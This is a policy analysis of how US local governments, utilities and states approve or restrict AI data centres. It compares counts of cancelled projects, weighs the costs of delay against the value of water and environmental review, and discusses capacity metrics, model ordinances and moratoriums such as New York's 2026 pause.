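Local governments now often treat data centres more strictly than other development. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists places that have restricted data centres before any developer applied. In August 2026 Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium until 2031, citing limits on the local water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused data-centre construction for 18 months to write land-use and environmental rules.

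Comparing a data centre with, say, a large food-processing plant before the same council in the same year would settle whether urgency about AI drives the approvals. For a fair comparison, the plant would have to need a similar amount of water on its peak day. Nobody has done this systematically, though Imperial County's defenders offer part of the comparison when they point to the 225 other uses that its zoning allows without a study.

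### Counting refusals and cancellations

The number of projects that fail is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that local officials get caught up in the urgency about AI and approve projects. Several groups count the failed projects, and their figures differ because they count different things.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* puts their total value for 2025 at $156 billion or more, counting only projects with publicly disclosed values, though the same page also gives $152 billion. Fortune (2026) reports at least 48 such projects. A delayed project stays in the total even if the developer later builds it.

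Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) found at least 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, counting only those that followed local opposition and drawing on press accounts, public records and project announcements. Heatmap News counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

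Gutierrez applies the strictest rules. A project counts if it would draw at least 100 megawatts or the developer described it as serving AI, and if opposition directly caused its failure. Projects that failed for lack of a grid connection do not count.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | At least $156 billion |
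| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap News | 2025 | Cancelled after opposition | At least 25 | – |
| Heatmap News | January to March 2026 | Cancelled after opposition | At least 20 | More than $41.7 billion |
| Gutierrez | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Large or AI projects cancelled, withdrawn or stalled by opposition | 46 | $137 to $172 billion |

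In the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch's count was nearly four times Heatmap's, and the value was about three times as high. Most of that gap probably comes from counting delays as well as cancellations, so describing the $156 billion as cancelled investment overstates it. The values are also those developers announced, and a few very large projects dominate them. One campus near Port St. Lucie, Florida, worth up to $13.5 billion, makes up about a third of Heatmap's total for that quarter.

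The Florida case also shows how hard it is to assign a cause. The developers lost a planning board vote in October 2025 but withdrew only in February, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation. Some projects are late for reasons unrelated to neighbours' opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the projects due worldwide this year could be delayed, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

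More recent figures are mixed. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down from the first quarter, according to *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026). Opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026), which uses data from Relae, formerly Carbon Direct. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

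Refusals rose as national urgency about AI grew. Of the 25 cancellations in 2025, 21 came in the second half of the year, and Trump signed his order in July. If the order was meant to persuade local officials, it failed in these cases. It may have helped opponents by making the issue national, though the larger number of proposals would have led to more disputes anyway.

Heatmap News' *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reported that nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025, which is about four times the number cancelled. The Water Foundation counts nearly 3,000 data centres in development in the United States, so 20 cancellations are less than 1% of the total. Most projects still go ahead, some despite local opposition. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

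Of the 46 cancelled projects in Gutierrez's data, developers withdrew 20 before a formal vote, and a board or council formally refused only seven. (The outcomes he lists add up to 47, so he has probably counted one project twice.) Residents often stopped these projects by making them politically difficult, so officials might otherwise have been glad to approve them.

Residents also do not win everywhere. Only two of the 46 projects were in places where the share of people on low incomes ranks in the top fifth nationally, and only four were in places that rank as high for the share of people of colour. Gutierrez suggests that successful opposition depends on local civic organisations. That would fit the explanations based on secrecy and understaffing, because a place without an active residents' group or a full planning office is less likely to ask for a study. Testing this would require the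 same figures for approved projects.

### How far urgency explains decisions at each level

Urgency about AI speeds up approvals in the US federal government. Officials say so, and they have written exclusions, a funding programme and priority rules that depend on it. The rules are the same whether officials believe in the AI race or are using it to help the industry, so their motive makes little difference to a town. However, those rules decide few questions about water.

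Britain's national programme is openly about AI, and is named AI Growth Zones. The Iver decision is a poor example of this focus, because its recorded reasons were jobs and need, and the error was an ordinary one about promises that nobody had secured.

American states compete for investment mostly through tax breaks, several of which predate the AI boom. Their motives are the hardest to separate, because a governor who wants data centres for the revenue loses nothing by also talking about beating China.

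The evidence that AI urgency drives approvals is weakest for water utilities. They reserve capacity because they have unused permits, ageing pipes and a customer willing to pay, and they would do the same for a bottler. The evidence is of intermediate strength for city and county planners. The few available records suggest that their decisions depend on legal classification and local revenue, and the rise in cancellations is evidence against national urgency overriding local judgment. But urgency can't be ruled out without a sample of council minutes.

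Urgency affects approvals most broadly through the companies. Because they are racing to build, they submit larger projects, more of them, and sometimes unfinished designs to authorities whose rules and staffing suit smaller customers. Repealing Trump's order would do little about that, and it would not change Imperial County's zoning list or Wilmington's reservoir contract.

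## Whether urgency justifies faster approval

Urgency can justify a fast approval even if the approval was rushed for other reasons. A council that approves a data centre for the tax revenue may still be right to hurry if the country badly needs the computing power. The case for early approval depends on whether a delay of some months matters a great deal and whether environmental assessment causes that delay. There is decent evidence that months matter to AI companies, but much weaker evidence that assessment holds up most projects.

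### The case for speed

Governments argue for faster approval mainly by citing international competition. President Trump's order in the Federal Register promises to "vault the United States further into the lead" in critical technologies, and the White House's AI Action Plan warns that China has been expanding its grid faster than the United States.

Companies also have a commercial reason to hurry. *AI scaling*, a collection of research notes from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, includes an estimate that demand for AI models' output is growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, if a site due to set the record opened ten months late, the record would by then be 2.7 times the site's capacity.

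AI research needs computing power too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the leading AI company Anthropic, calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for that work. Epoch AI says the top companies may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI computing power. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the world builds new computing capacity.

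The leaders' advantage over their rivals is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, puts the average gap since January at four months. A ten-month environmental review would last about three times as long as Kimi's lag.

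Supporters of permitting reform also argue that opponents can use reviews to obstruct projects they could not defeat on the merits. ACORE, a renewable energy trade group, told a Senate committee that agencies lengthen their studies to make them "litigation-proof", and that years of lawsuits may follow anyway. Its members want wind farms and power lines, so the complaint is not an attempt to win special treatment for data centres. E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* quotes Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, promising hard deadlines "without weakening a single environmental protection".

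### What a few months are worth

The small gap between American and Chinese models can also count against the urgency argument. The United States has more data centres than any other country, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind in Raschka's comparison. If computing power decided who led, the American lead should be larger. Kaplan writes that most recent gains have come from better algorithms, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders tend to assume. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, so the true lead may be larger.

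Most AI computing power is not used for the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's total in 2025. The rest has commercial value, but the developer of a data centre that will run a shop's customer-service chatbot has an ordinary business reason for wanting faster approval, and the developer of a bottling plant could give a similar one.

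A single site is also a small part of data centres' national electricity use. Smith and colleagues' estimate of 192 terawatt-hours for 2024 is an average draw of about 22 gigawatts, so a 100-megawatt site would have been about half a percent of it. But a rule that delayed every site by ten months would leave the country with about 15% less capacity at any given time than it would otherwise have, because data centres' electricity use grows by about 22% a year in the same forecast. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that nothing else was delaying any of the sites.

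The national argument is therefore more relevant to general rules than to a waiver for one project. A supporter of speed could fairly reply that if every council treated its own site as too small to matter, the whole country would slow down. That is a good reason for national governments to pay for faster studies, but not for a town to go without one.

Not everyone inside the leading AI companies wants maximum speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on pacing the most advanced work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that each company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These proposals concern training new models, so companies would still want data centres to serve customers.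 But if they adopted such limits, a few months' delay at one site would matter less to the race.

### The case for assessing first

The main reason to study the water early is that a promise of capacity is hard to take back. A signed contract commits capacity years before the customer uses any water. Han and colleagues report that systems serving between 10,001 and 50,000 people had an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day (MGD) in the latest national survey, from 2006. The 100-megawatt site described earlier, which uses evaporation in hot weather, would need 1.9 MGD on its peak day. A town that signs first may find that it has no capacity left for new homes and that it can reverse the decision only by breaking a 20-year contract.

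The Water Foundation warns that residential customers, who had no part in the deal, can also end up paying for upgrades that a data centre needs. Even a developer that agrees to pay its share might cancel halfway or use far less water than it forecast, leaving the utility with a plant to maintain. The electricity system has long had this problem. More than 40% of proposed power stations withdraw even after signing a grid agreement, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Nobody has comparable figures for water reservations. A fee for unused capacity, like the one proposed in Wilmington, is a sensible protection.

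The effects of separate projects also add up. Data centres cluster where land and power are cheap and taxes are low, so several may depend on the same river. Each utility's capacity check counts only its own commitments, so three towns on one river could all pass their checks and together take too much water in a dry August. An assessment of one site might also miss this, unless the authority asks about the other two. These combined effects are a stronger reason for a regional study than for a study of each building.

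All of this depends on studies changing what companies build. Studies sometimes do, as when Google switched to air cooling in Santiago, but the authority does not have to follow their findings.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for environmental impact statements, the full form of US federal review, finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 99% of federal reviews take a shorter form. The American Public Power Association and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) provides figures for the grid, and Han and colleagues provide them for water.

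| Step | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter federal review | 9.6 months on average | Transport projects whose review began and ended in 2021–23 |
| Full federal review | 2.2 years (median) | Statements finished in 2024 |
| Grid agreement for a new power station | Well over 3 years (median) | Agreements signed in 2025 |
| Power station, from grid request to operation | 4.8 years (median) | Stations that opened in the first half of 2026 |
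| Large expansion of water supply | About 6 years | Lebanon, Indiana, due in 2031 |
| New water source | About 20 years or more | From the search to first use |

The 9.6-month figure is probably too low, because the sample leaves out reviews that ran past the end of 2023. ACORE cites a much longer average of 4.5 years for full studies. That average covers 2010 to 2018, includes the wait for a signed decision, and is raised by a few very slow reviews. Both sets of figures are accurate, but the recent median is a better guide to how long a new project's review would take.

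If all these steps began on the same day, the review would usually finish first. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours strong regulation, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. It also cites a 2011 official finding that there was little data either way, so its conclusion deserves some caution.

The grid figures are for power stations, and a data centre that only buys electricity goes through a different process. Some developers avoid the grid queue by building gas generators on site. The urgency argument is strongest at old factories that have a large power connection and spare water. Such sites exist, and a review could be the slowest step left there. A thorough review can take a long time. Work on Micron's chip complex in New York began in January 2026, more than three years after the company announced the project,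 though the review did not account for all of that time.

Reviews can also slow data centres indirectly, by delaying the power lines that supply them. Most data centres need no federal study, but many long power lines do. ACORE reports that transmission lines made up half of the federal fast-track projects that took longer than the 4.5-year average. A government that wants data centres built sooner would probably gain more from speeding up power-line reviews than from excusing a town from a water study.

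Skipping a review can also lose time. Imperial County signed its first exemption in November 2025, and a judge ordered a full review ten months later. California law gives an authority a year to finish a full report on a private project, though many reports take longer. If the county had started a report when it signed the exemption, it might have been close to finished by the end of 2026. In Minnesota, a judge stopped work on Google's Pine Island site weeks before construction was due to start.

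The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that federal agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits. It warned that shorter documents might do as much harm as good. The comparison does not prove that faster reviews caused the lawsuits, because the Forest Service also approves logging, which people would contest however long the review took.

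### An illustrative sum

The sum below uses round inputs and is an illustration, not an estimate for any real site. Studying first is worthwhile if:

chance that the study prevents a harm × cost of that harm > cost of delay per month × months the study adds

At the same cost per megawatt as the $10 billion, 330-megawatt plan in Imperial County, a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts would cost about $3 billion. If the owner expects to earn 4% a year more than the money would earn elsewhere, each month of delay costs $10 million. A ten-month study would then cost the owner $100 million if nothing else were holding up the site.

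Suppose also that the site needs 2 MGD on its peak day from a system without that much spare capacity. Han and colleagues reviewed 17 water projects and put the cost of new capacity at $10 million to $40 million per MGD, so replacing the lost capacity would cost up to $80 million. If the study has a 20% chance of preventing that expense, it is worth up to $16 million.

| Situation | Months added | Cost of delay | Chance of preventing harm | Cost of harm | Value of study | Better choice |
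|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site could otherwise open at once | 10 | $100m | 20% | $80m | $16m | Approve first |
| Same site, with a 90-day study of water alone | 3 | $30m | 20% | $80m | $16m | Approve first |
| Site is waiting for power or pipes anyway | 1 | $10m | 20% | $80m | $16m | Study first |
| Town would need $300m of new supply | 10 | $100m | 20% | $300m | $60m | Approve first |
| Same town, with an aquifer already in doubt | 10 | $100m | 50% | $300m | $150m | Study first |

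Most cases depend on how many months the study adds. With the inputs in the top row, even if an $80 million harm were certain, it would not outweigh ten months of delay, but the study is worthwhile if it adds less than about seven weeks. It may add no delay at a site that has to wait years for a water main. If delay cost $50 million a month, as a company racing its rivals might claim, the study would be worthwhile only if it added less than about ten days.

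The risk of a lawsuit reduces the advantage of approving before the study. If skipping the study leaves a 25% chance that a court halts the project for 20 months, ten for the case and ten for the study it orders, the expected delay is five months. That delay costs $50 million and brings the total cost of skipping the study in the top row to $66 million. The two choices cost the same if the chance of a halt is about 42%. A halt after construction starts would cost more per month, because the owner would already have spent much of the $3 billion.

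The developer, its customers and a county waiting for tax revenue bear most of the cost of delay, while water customers, owners of nearby wells and towns downstream bear most of the harm that a study might prevent. A developer that pays nothing towards that harm will want to skip the study even when the expected harm outweighs the cost of delay. This comparison also assigns no monetary value to a dry stretch of river, a family's failed well or any national benefit from faster AI development. A supporter of the urgency argument would need to say how large that national benefit is for one site.

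### Starting the study earlier

The easiest improvement is to study a project's effects on water while engineers design the site and the developer waits for power. The *NEPA insights fact sheet* (2026) from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental organisation, recommends wider use of programmatic reviews, in which an agency studies a whole area or type of project once and each later project gets a shorter review of what is specific to it. The group says this can speed up projects without weakening the review.

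In 2012 the Bureau of Land Management finished a study of whole zones of western desert for solar farms. In 2015 it approved three solar projects in one Nevada zone after reviews of about ten months, less than half the usual time.

A county could do the same for water by working out how much its source can supply in a dry August and publishing the figure before any developer approaches it. But an agency can apply an old study too broadly, as the bureau did when it reused a solar plant's analysis for a data centre near Boulder City. The Pine Island case also shows the risk of studying an area too vaguely. The area study would need to state a peak-day limit, so that any project exceeding it gets its own full review.

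### Reserving water on conditions

A utility could also sign a contract that takes effect only once an environmental study is complete. The developer would keep its place in the queue, and the town could still withdraw. Batavia, Illinois, has similarly made its electricity deal depend on a later water contract, though the council has not made either deal depend on an environmental study.

A water study need not take long. California gives a supplier 90 days to prepare a water supply assessment, the study that Imperial County's exemption avoided. It does not cover wells or wildlife, so it could replace only part of a full environmental assessment.

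A condition is useful only if it includes a number that someone can check. Han and colleagues propose that operators publish peak water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour on the worst day of the year. For a site with a steady computing load, this equals the annual WUE multiplied by the peaking factor. The two example sites have annual figures of 0.38 and 1.0 litres but peak figures of about 2.3 and 2.0, so their ranking reverses.

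Government records for a campus in Leesburg, Virginia, imply a planned peak water use of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, about eight times the operator's annual average for the region. New Jersey now requires operators to report peak use, but its law is too new to have produced results.

Sultana and Ahmed suggest grading water figures by how far outsiders can trust them:

| Level | What stands behind the figure |
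|---|---|
| 0 | No public data |
| 1 | The developer's forecast, with no enforcement |
| 2 | A cap with contractual penalties, but no independent meter |
| 3 | A cap that the utility checks by meter, with the totals kept private |
| 4 | An independent auditor with direct access to the readings |

They put Yorkville, Illinois, at level 2 and DeKalb at level 3. A town could reasonably insist on level 3 and publish the readings, which would cost it almost nothing.

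### Making developers pay for capacity

Han and colleagues also propose that a data centre should be "water capacity neutral", which means adding as much peak capacity to the local system as it takes. They measure this with a score:

score = (capacity the developer adds − capacity the utility allocates to it) ÷ capacity available before the project

Port Washington, Wisconsin, had a little under 2 MGD available when a developer asked for 1.2 MGD. The score would have been about −0.6 if the developer had added no capacity and zero if it had added 1.2 MGD. A score below −1 means the system cannot supply the site.

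Some developers already pay for upgrades, though not always for enough to reach zero. The table compares the price of capacity in four places. The costs cover different kinds of work, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Place | Peak capacity | Cost | Cost per MGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana | 25 MGD of new supply, partly paid for by the state | $560 million | $22 million |
| Botetourt County, Virginia | Up to 8 MGD | About $300 million | $38 million |
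| Leesburg, Virginia | 0.64 MGD, with sewer improvements | $25 million | $39 million |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.2 MGD | More than $100 million | More than $83 million |

These sums are small compared with a $3 billion building. In the illustrative calculation, a developer that paid for replacement capacity would bear the $80 million harm itself, so it would have its own reason to look for problems early.

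The score measures pipes and treatment plants but not rivers, so a developer could reach zero by paying for a larger intake on a river that already runs low. Money does not remove the wait either. For example, Meta's campus in Lebanon may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031. Developer funding protects water bills fairly well, but it does not replace a study of the water source.

### Using less drinking water

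Dry cooling is the surest way to avoid a local water problem, and it has the best record of the options here. Google adopted it in Santiago and developers adopted it in Yorkville, Illinois, both after public pressure. Its main drawback is that it uses more electricity on hot afternoons.

Hybrid designs, which evaporate water only in hot weather, may do little to reduce peak water demand. One Wisconsin campus expects to need water for at most 480 hours a year, about 5% of the time, and still asked for 0.7 MGD. Dry cooling uses more power, so Han and colleagues suggest running it at midday, when solar power is plentiful and water evaporates fastest, and saving water for the hours when the grid is short of power. This would work best if the water utility and the grid operator could both tell the site when to switch.

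Cooling with recycled water, usually treated sewage, reduces demand on the drinking-water plant. Google has cooled its data centre in Douglas County, Georgia, this way for more than a decade. Given the failed plan in Imperial County, an authority should ask for a signed supply contract before it relies on a promise of recycled water. Recycled water does less to protect the river. If the sewage works would otherwise have returned the treated water to the river, evaporating it in a cooling tower leaves less for users downstream.

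### The model ordinance

Horwitt and Raffensperger published a model ordinance in September 2026 for towns that want to control large water users, including data centres and carbon-capture plants. It applies the precautionary principle, under which a government acts to prevent harm before the science is certain. It moves the usual burden of proof from residents to the developer, who has to show that the project is safe. Any project that affects a community's water also needs that community's "free, prior and informed consent", a standard best known from the rights of indigenous peoples.

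Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense for water, because the developer already knows the site's peak-day water demand and cooling design. The consent rule is harder to defend, because it could let neighbours veto a dry-cooled site that takes almost no mains water, and the same veto would apply to a factory the town needs. A precautionary approach also has to consider the harms of the alternatives, since refusing water may mean that someone else lives beside a new gas plant.

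The ordinance is too recent to have a track record. Pulaski County's experience in Arkansas suggests that a town adopting it should expect a lawsuit. The town should also write its factual findings into the text, because Imperial County's freeze failed in court when its ordinances lacked such findings.

### Temporary moratoriums

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause large data centres statewide. Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, reports that the pause lasts up to a year and covers sites that could draw at least 50 megawatts, unless their applications for certain state permits were already complete. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) says the state will write rules during the pause to protect the environment and the power grid. The exemption for complete applications is fair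 to companies that had followed the old rules. The 50-megawatt threshold is less suited to regulating water use, because a smaller site with cooling towers may need more water than a larger dry-cooled one.

*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that fourteen state legislatures have bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it. Cities and counties have enacted most of the restrictions in force.

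New York's pause has not ended the debate. In early December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Governor Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state when the pause began. Many would have had to wait for power anyway, so the year's pause probably delays them by less than a year.

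A moratorium delays every project, including those that would have passed any sensible test, so its value depends on what officials do with the time. Ypsilanti's utility in Michigan has the specific task of updating a 2018 wastewater plan. Champaign County, Illinois, began a year-long moratorium in April 2026 and will need criteria for judging projects when it ends. A state bill that would have required the largest data centres to report their water use every quarter failed in the 2026 legislative session, so the county will have to write its own requirements.
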